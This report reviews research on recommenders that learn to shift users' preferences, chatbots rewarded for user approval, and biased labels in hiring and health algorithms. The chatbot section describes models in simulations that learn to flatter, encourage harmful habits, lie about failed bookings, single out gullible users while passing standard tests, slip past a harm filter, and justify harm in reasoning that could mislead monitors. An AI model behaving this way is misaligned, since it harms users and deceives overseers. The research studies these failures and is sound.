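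Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source. It earned a similar reward, so a company could have avoided tampering with little loss of reward. Yet the recommender learned the tampering strategy every time they repeated the training. The training used only five kinds of simulated user, and the result depends on the polarisation rule. If partisans became more extreme by reading their own side's articles, the recommender would have no reason to show them the other side's first.

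### Estimating the shift before launch

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. In their simulation, users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with particular tastes also chose less randomly, so the recommender earned more reward from serving them.

The researchers scored the items that users chose by the users' tastes at the time (ordinary engagement), by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained a version of the far-sighted recommender to maximise the sum of all three scores, which in effect penalises it for moving people away from their initial tastes or from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

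| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but from items that would have been worthless to the same users when they first arrived. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and left users much closer to both baselines.

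A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to infer tastes from choices. They then used it to simulate how people would change under a new recommender. The estimates were too favourable to the far-sighted system. When its items were scored by users' starting tastes, the estimated score was 1.28 and the true score was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the systems in the right order. The method requires an assumption about how people choose between items. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately picked a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to shift tastes.

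### Simulations and real platforms

All of this learned manipulation took place in simulations with artificial users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, and none of the 2026 papers discussed here measures it either.

Researchers also disagree about how many platforms use reinforcement learning, the riskiest kind of training. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook and other major platforms had begun to adopt it, but one of the two Facebook papers they cite is about how often to deliver a product. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe recommenders trained this way as "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed.

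There is better evidence for the weaker claim that deployed feeds change people. In the X experiment, people who turned on the algorithm followed new accounts and shifted some of their political views. That is an induced shift, but the experiment doesn't show that the new views earned X more engagement, or that training had selected posts for that effect. Proving that a platform exploits tampering would be even harder. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires comparing the platform's system with one trained on users whose preferences never respond to recommendations, and such users exist only in simulations.

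Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a system can cause harm without planning ahead. Functional misalignment is her term for the gap between a behavioural proxy and the intended outcome. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained for accuracy will favour them. Retraining can then turn small initial biases into large ones across millions of people.

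Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose songs by unknown artists from lists ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, different songs became popular in otherwise identical groups, and quality was a poor predictor of success. This is good evidence that ranking can reinforce early popularity, but the experiment measured downloads, not lasting tastes. Lerman presents no new data, and she acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems. Her claim that algorithms drive affective polarisation also goes beyond what the trials on Facebook, Instagram and X found.

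### How large a penalty has to be

Carroll and colleagues gave their three scores equal weight, which worked in their simulation but wouldn't in the five-session example. Under the user's starting tastes, outrage would get 0.2 clicks in every session, or 1.0 in total, and news would get 1.5 in total. If the designer adds that score to the reward with a weight of w, outrage earns 2.6 + 1.0w and news earns 1.5 + 1.5w. When w is 1, outrage still earns more, 3.6 to 3.0. News earns more only when w is above 2.2.

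Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study such weights with control theory, the mathematics of devices like thermostats that act on the thing they measure. In their model, a user's opinion is a number x, with zero as neutral, and the feed recommends a stance u. Engagement is x times u, so it is greatest when someone with a strong opinion sees strong content that agrees with it. The feed incurs costs for polarised opinions, for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise settle, and for strong recommendations. For one user and one topic, with a neutral baseline, the lowest cost the feed can achieve at any moment is:

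(w_P + w_D − w_E² / 4w_X) × x²

Here w_E is the weight on engagement, and w_P, w_D and w_X are the weights on polarisation, departure from the baseline and strength of recommendation. If the expression in brackets is positive, extreme opinions lower the feed's score. If it is negative, the score keeps rising as the user becomes more extreme. With the three penalty weights at 1, the expression turns negative once w_E exceeds about 2.83. Because w_E is squared, doubling it requires four times as much total weight on polarisation and departure to compensate.

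A similar condition guarantees stable opinions in the full model, which has many connected users and several topics. When that condition doesn't hold, Mariano and Frasca construct cases in which opinions grow without limit, and one in which no recommendation achieves the best possible score. Their follow-up, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for recommending stances far from the user's current opinion. By their condition, a penalty weight of 1 in the one-user case raises the limit on w_E only to about 2.90, because the penalty also encourages the feed to echo what the user already thinks.

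The model lets opinions grow without limit and assumes the platform knows every user's opinions and how strongly friends influence each other. Neither is true in practice, so the formulas can't supply weights for a real feed. They do show that a penalty for polarisation is not enough if the weight on engagement is too high.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose not rewarding the system for changing its users. A recommendation can earn reward directly, when someone clicks on it, or indirectly, when it changes their tastes and therefore their later clicks. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the user's preferences. In the five-session example, outrage would count for 0.2 in every session, because the other 0.4 comes from the acquired taste. Its total would be 1.0,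 so the system would choose news. The designer also wouldn't have to pick a penalty weight.

Keeping tastes fixed would also not raise the system's reward. With a penalty based on starting tastes, though, a feed can score better by steering people away from new interests.

Training requires data on what users would have clicked on if their tastes had developed differently, but logs record only what they did click on. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a simpler, related idea, which is to reward a system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's initial preferences. If that user later develops an interest in politics independently, the feed will still show them very little of it. A system without an incentive to change people can also change them by accident, like the short-sighted feed that happened to show outrage once. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues'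 toy news site and reported dangers as well as opportunities.

### Which changes are legitimate?

If we replace outrage with jazz in the five-session example, the numbers stay the same. A listener may find jazz difficult at first, come to love it, and be glad that the far-sighted system kept recommending it. A penalty large enough to stop the feed from promoting outrage would also stop it from promoting jazz.

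Each baseline implies a view about which changes are acceptable. If the baseline is people's starting tastes, all change is suspect, including learning. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers use random recommendations instead. But a random feed also influences people, and it favours whatever publishers produce most of.

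Krueger and colleagues suggest that designers shouldn't try to prevent changes in users' preferences that come from good arguments or evidence. Whether a change is legitimate then depends on how it happened, which designers can't tell from a log of clicks. They also describe a system that warns drivers of collisions, and so changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts. Nobody objects to this, because the system was meant to reduce crashes. People have no similar agreement about what a feed should lead them to want.

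Asking users doesn't fully settle the matter. Lerman recommends surveys of people's considered preferences, but notes that exposure to algorithms may reshape their values. Someone who has acquired a taste for outrage may sincerely approve of it, though a year earlier they might have rejected both outrage and jazz. Krueger and colleagues warn that this problem can arise wherever training relies on human feedback, including in chatbots that learn from their users' ratings.

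## What happens when chatbots are rewarded for pleasing their users?

Rewarding a chatbot for its users' approval can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Approval is a reasonable thing to reward because people usually approve of correct and useful answers, but they also like to hear that they are right.

### How approval reaches the model

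User approval can influence a chatbot during training and again when the developer decides what to release. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of the model, which was then ChatGPT's default. For each update, engineers try many small training changes separately, then combine them into a candidate model for testing before launch.

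Training on users' ratings makes flattering replies more likely, and the launch test then favours the candidate models that users like, so flattery can be rewarded twice. As with feeds, a launch test can also favour models that users return to, even if usage data never enters training.

Users' ratings cost less than those of paid contractors, but models can exploit them more easily. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the contractor who will judge its answer. But users reveal their opinions and worries in the conversation, so a model can learn to tell each person what they want to hear.

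### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

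The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse.

Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but several such changes can together favour flattery. As an invented example, suppose that the primary reward favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.5 points, and that each of three changes favours the flattering reply by 0.2. Any one change leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.3, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. OpenAI published neither its weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings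 contributed.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally had good results, and users in the A/B test, which compared the new model with the old one, seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the new model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

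OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Return rates and users in crisis

OpenAI wrote little about usage in its account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives some of the background, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Four employees told the reporters that the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each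 day.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to three employees in the Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The report also casts doubt on how much the rollback fixed. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

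Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. One of the three who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with the chatbot and whose parents later sued OpenAI. The cases show that serious harm can occur alongside heavy use of a validating chatbot, but not how often the chatbot caused it, since people in distress may use chatbots more. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over the spring and summer.

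OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show what caused them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A company that measures success by daily return visits would count those users as successes, whether heavy use made them worse off or people who were already worse off used the chatbot more.

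### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

The GPT-4o update mixed ratings with many other signals. Williams and colleagues tested what happens when ratings are the only reward. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies.

Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only examples labelled good or bad, for instance by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and the researchers selected those with the best and worst feedback. Training then made the chatbot's replies in the best conversations more likely and its replies in the worst less likely. The updated model held the next round of conversations. The team did this in four settings.

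| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful habit that the user wanted to continue | Encourage the habit, even when it involved violence, theft or drugs |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
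| Action advice | Leading an undecided user to try something risky, which the simulated user then enjoyed | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In most of the settings, the original model almost never behaved this way, so the training had to build on small random variations in its replies.

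In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy talk, where many people would resent a chatbot that encouraged their addiction. The researchers therefore repeated that setting with a mix of susceptible and non-susceptible users. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes that described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

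A small minority was enough because of how the chatbot was rewarded. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of honest advice. A chatbot that is honest with everyone pleases 98 users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2. One that can tell the groups apart and give each the response it approves of pleases all 100. Personalisation, which companies usually present as a benefit, is the only way to get the highest score here.

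Standard tests would probably miss such a model. Those for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training, even when all users rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been wrongly reassured.

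The other safeguard was a filter in which a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed it from the training data if the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The team tried several versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at detecting this behaviour, and users would also find it harder to notice. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most overtly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline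 ones that remained.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. A monitor that relied on such reasoning could be misled, although nobody knows how well the reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

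### How far the simulations apply

The outcome depends largely on the simulated ratings. If users gave low ratings to every lie about a booking, training would not reward the chatbot for lying. Williams and colleagues call the action-advice setting unrealistic, but they argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users give exploitable feedback. The therapy-talk experiment supports that argument, but it can't show how many such users there are or how easily a model could identify them from ordinary conversations.

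Llama-3-8B is also far smaller than the models in commercial chatbots. The same team repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and again found a large increase in harmful behaviour, so the effect isn't limited to one model. They expected longer training conversations to produce more manipulation, but training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm.

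A 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues provides evidence from real people. Training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update is weaker evidence. It shows that a deployed chatbot can become more sycophantic after its developer gives ratings more influence, but OpenAI reported no sign that the model singled out susceptible users.

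### Competing for customers, voters and attention

Like developers, a shop or a political campaign can train a model to please an audience, by tuning an open model to win customers or votes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

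GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each read two messages at a time and chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, the model being trained learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. The table shows the results of text feedback. A win rate of 50% means that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were harmful.

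| Task | Win rate (Qwen, Llama) | Type of harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5%, 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | 53.0%, 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections | 53.0%, 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | 57.5%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
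| Social media | 57.5%, 52.4% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, an article about a bombing gave the death toll as at least 78. The untrained model's post left out the death toll, while the trained model's post put it at 80.

The paper's best-known figures are relative increases, which makes them sound more dramatic. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media means that disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's disinformation fell by 29%. Two of the headline trade-offs also combine results from different training runs. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both results are from Llama, but the sales gain came from training with the simpler method and the rise in deception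 came from training with text feedback. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Some of the changes are also tiny in absolute terms. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four more messages among 1,024 products. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Populism is a debatable measure of harm, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views.

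The researchers also tested one trained model on people. In 925 comparisons, participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. This shows that the gain in appeal carried over to people, but it doesn't show that people would reward false claims they could check. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish fabrications. They found that OpenAI's service refused to tune a model on election content but had no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

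### Sycophantic advice and users' judgement

Experiments have tested how sycophantic advice affects people and how they rate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 chatbot models endorsed what a user had done. On average, they did so 49% more often than human advisers. The team also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. They chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

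They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than those who had used the other version, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiments, which used written scenarios, the effects on judgement were about the same whether the advice was warm or neutral in tone, and whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

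Participants still preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people in the live conversations rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, were 13% more likely to say they would use that chatbot again, and trusted it more. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings would reward the sycophancy that made people less willing to apologise.

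These experiments may overstate the effect of flattery, because their comparison chatbot was not neutral. In the live experiment, the researchers told the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other chatbot to treat them as unjustified. Some of the difference in judgement and ratings could therefore come from the second chatbot's criticism rather than the first one's praise.

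Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict, or reduce how much they considered that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that agreement alone may affect people's judgement less than the earlier comparison implies.

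The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal problems with an assigned chatbot 12 times. People assigned a sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it than people assigned a neutral one, and were nearly as likely to turn to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent with other people, intellectual humility or emotional well-being. The effects are small, but they could matter because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

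### Why people rate flattery highly

People may not notice sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the other one. But people can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others, by 2.3 standard deviations.

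Flattery also gives people something they value apart from good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user liked feeling understood or found the advice useful.

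Other evidence suggests that users penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one. Participants rated the objective version lower for respect than the most sycophantic version (an average of 3.66, compared with 4.47), but they did not rate the ordinary chatbot significantly differently from either sycophantic version. A developer might therefore gain little approval by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but lose some by making it more objective. The number of exchanges per conversation was also similar for all four versions.

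### Would long-term satisfaction be a better reward?

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help if users tired of flattery, as many users of the April update quickly did. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and increasingly felt that it understood them, so a satisfaction survey at the end would still have favoured it.

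OpenAI has also let users choose ChatGPT's personality. This respects people's different preferences, but Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such options are enough, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic style after trying the alternatives.

OpenAI has shown that it can make a chatbot less sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. They also report that outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder.

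OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. A chatbot would also get return visits by being a more agreeable listener than the user's friends. Four employees said that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

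## Why can an accurate hiring prediction still discriminate?

Personnel files don't record whether someone is a good employee, so a hiring tool predicts a label instead, such as review scores, length of stay, sales, hours worked or past hiring decisions. If the label understates one group's work, a tool that predicts the label accurately will also understate that group's work.

Even a simple job has several possible labels. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, list four for a shop cashier: how often the till balances, punctuality, how often customers return, and total sales. They also imagine a police department that trains a hiring tool on arrests. The tool would favour applicants who are likely to make many arrests over those who would build better rapport with the community.

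### How bias gets into the label

An accurate model can discriminate most directly by predicting past hiring decisions. If managers turned down good female applicants, a model that learns to imitate them will turn down similar women. Kleinberg and colleagues think that predicting a human judgement is perhaps the most important way builders discriminate by accident. Review scores and customer ratings are human judgements too. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) cites extensive evidence that performance reviews are often discriminatory. For some groups, reviews are a less reliable measure of people's work and are lower than that work deserves.

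Labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion can also be biased. A data-entry firm might count hours at work instead of entries because it considers an unused computer a waste. Men and women may work different hours because of their responsibilities at home, even if they enter the same amount of data. If women leave a firm early because their colleagues are hostile, using length of stay as the label counts the firm's failing against female applicants. Sales figures depend partly on which customers a manager assigns to each salesperson, and on those customers' prejudices.

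Two defensible labels can favour different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on financial analysts in which men's earnings forecasts were slightly more accurate on average, while women had better professional reputations. A bank would therefore tend to favour men if it trained its hiring tool on forecast accuracy, and women if it used reputation.

### An invented example with perfect predictions

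Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and each group has one person at every level of true quality from 1 to 100. Supervisors review the first group accurately but mark everyone in the second group 10 points too low. A model predicts these reviews perfectly, and the employer interviews everyone with a predicted score above 80.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True quality of those selected | 81 to 100 | 91 to 100 |
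| Number selected | 20 | 10 |
| Errors, judged by reviews | 0 | 0 |
| Errors, judged by true quality | 0 | 10 |
| Average true quality of those selected | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| Average review of those selected | 90.5 | 85.5 |

A common fairness test compares error rates between groups. An auditor might calculate the share of people with reviews above 80 whom the model rejected, and find that it is zero for both groups. The ten people it wrongly rejected have a true quality of 81 to 90, but their reviews are between 71 and 80, so the test counts them as correct rejections. Fawkes and colleagues describe a company that makes this mistake by checking its model for fairness against the same reviews it used for training.

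Comparing selection rates does reveal a difference, because the employer selects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, a ratio of 0.5. Under the four-fifths guideline in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact, which means a markedly lower selection rate for a protected group under a rule that is neutral on its face. (In October 2026 the federal employment commission sent for review a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines on employee selection, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).) The ratio works here because it doesn't use the label. Fawkes and colleagues found that this kind of comparison was the most robust to flaws in the data among the common fairness measures they studied.

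But a low ratio can't prove that the label is biased. A real employer sees only the reviews, and would get the same ratio of 0.5 if the reviews were accurate and the second group really were 10 points weaker. Kleinberg and colleagues note that real differences can have causes outside the firm, such as unequal schooling. To tell the two explanations apart, the employer needs evidence about quality besides the reviews.

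The employer may have little reason to look for the bias, because the biased label barely lowers the quality of its hires. The 30 best applicants by true quality include 15 from each group and have an average quality of 93, while the biased model's 30 average 92.2. If the employer hires the model's 30, later reviews will seem to confirm its predictions. The second group's hires are 5 points better on average than the first group's, but their reviews are 5 points lower.

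### What is known about Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case in hiring is a tool that Amazon abandoned, and most of what the public knows about it comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Five people familiar with the project told Dastin anonymously that a team in Edinburgh had worked since 2014 on software to find promising candidates, and that it rated them from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

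By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but the sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. Fortune (2018) went further and wrote that the team had decided this was impossible to prevent.

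The project failed partly because of bias, but Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

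Dastin doesn't specify what Amazon's model was trained to predict, so his report can't show whether Amazon chose a bad target. He attributes the bias to ten years of résumés that came mostly from men, but a shortage of women wouldn't necessarily produce it. Suppose that 1,000 men and 100 women had applied, and that Amazon had hired a tenth of each. A model trained to predict who was hired would have no systematic basis for lowering a score because of the word "women's". It would have one if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if the engineers had treated past résumés as examples of what to look for, since few of those résumés would contain the word.

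Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, favours an explanation of the second kind, that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data will reproduce the existing workforce. Accounts of the training data also differ. According to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* (2025), the tool compared candidates with Amazon's own technical staff, whereas Dastin says the training data consisted of résumés from everyone who had applied. The case is good evidence that a résumé tool can penalise women unintentionally, but weak evidence about the choice of label.

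### Health costs as a stand-in for need

Researchers have measured the effect of label choice most thoroughly in health care. Many American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race as an input. Its label was a patient's total medical cost in the following year, which stood in for how much care the patient needed.

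The software's label was cost, and by that measure it treated both groups alike. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some had more trouble getting to a clinic or finding time for appointments. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or receive different treatment from them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates Black patients' needs.

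The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, leaving out race each time and changing only the label. The table shows the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
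| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected for extra help, but the selected patients accounted for less of the total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable because the programme aims partly to save money. They also point out that an industry evaluation had rated ten such products by how well they predicted costs. But they note that these programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises and don't reduce costs overall, which favours the other two labels.

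The four-fifths guideline would not have caught this bias. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 14.1% of the top group under the cost label, so the model selected them at a slightly higher rate than White patients. Given how ill they were, it should have selected them at an even higher rate. The researchers could see this only because they had a separate measure of health.

Reports of this study often quote a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation rather than from changing the label. The researchers started with the original software's selections and replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. They used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict.

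Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients, but their decisions did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Changing the label helped more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

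Checking for such a problem may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could identify the least biased of the three labels using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. The method still needs alternative labels for the same people.

### Outcomes recorded only for people who were hired

The hospital had health records for patients whatever their score, but an employer has performance records only for the applicants it hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model that predicts job performance has to learn from people whom earlier managers chose, often based on interviews that the data doesn't include.

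People often sum up the danger as "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, showed that selective labels can have the opposite effect. To see how, suppose that many men and women apply with identical résumés. Within each sex, productivity is spread evenly from 1 to 100. The manager learns each person's productivity in an interview but doesn't write it down. Being biased, the manager hires men above 60 but women only above 80. An engineer could train a model on these records in three ways:

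| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Prediction for a man | Prediction for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hired the person | All applicants | 40% | 20% |
| Productivity | Only people hired | 80.5 | 90.5 |
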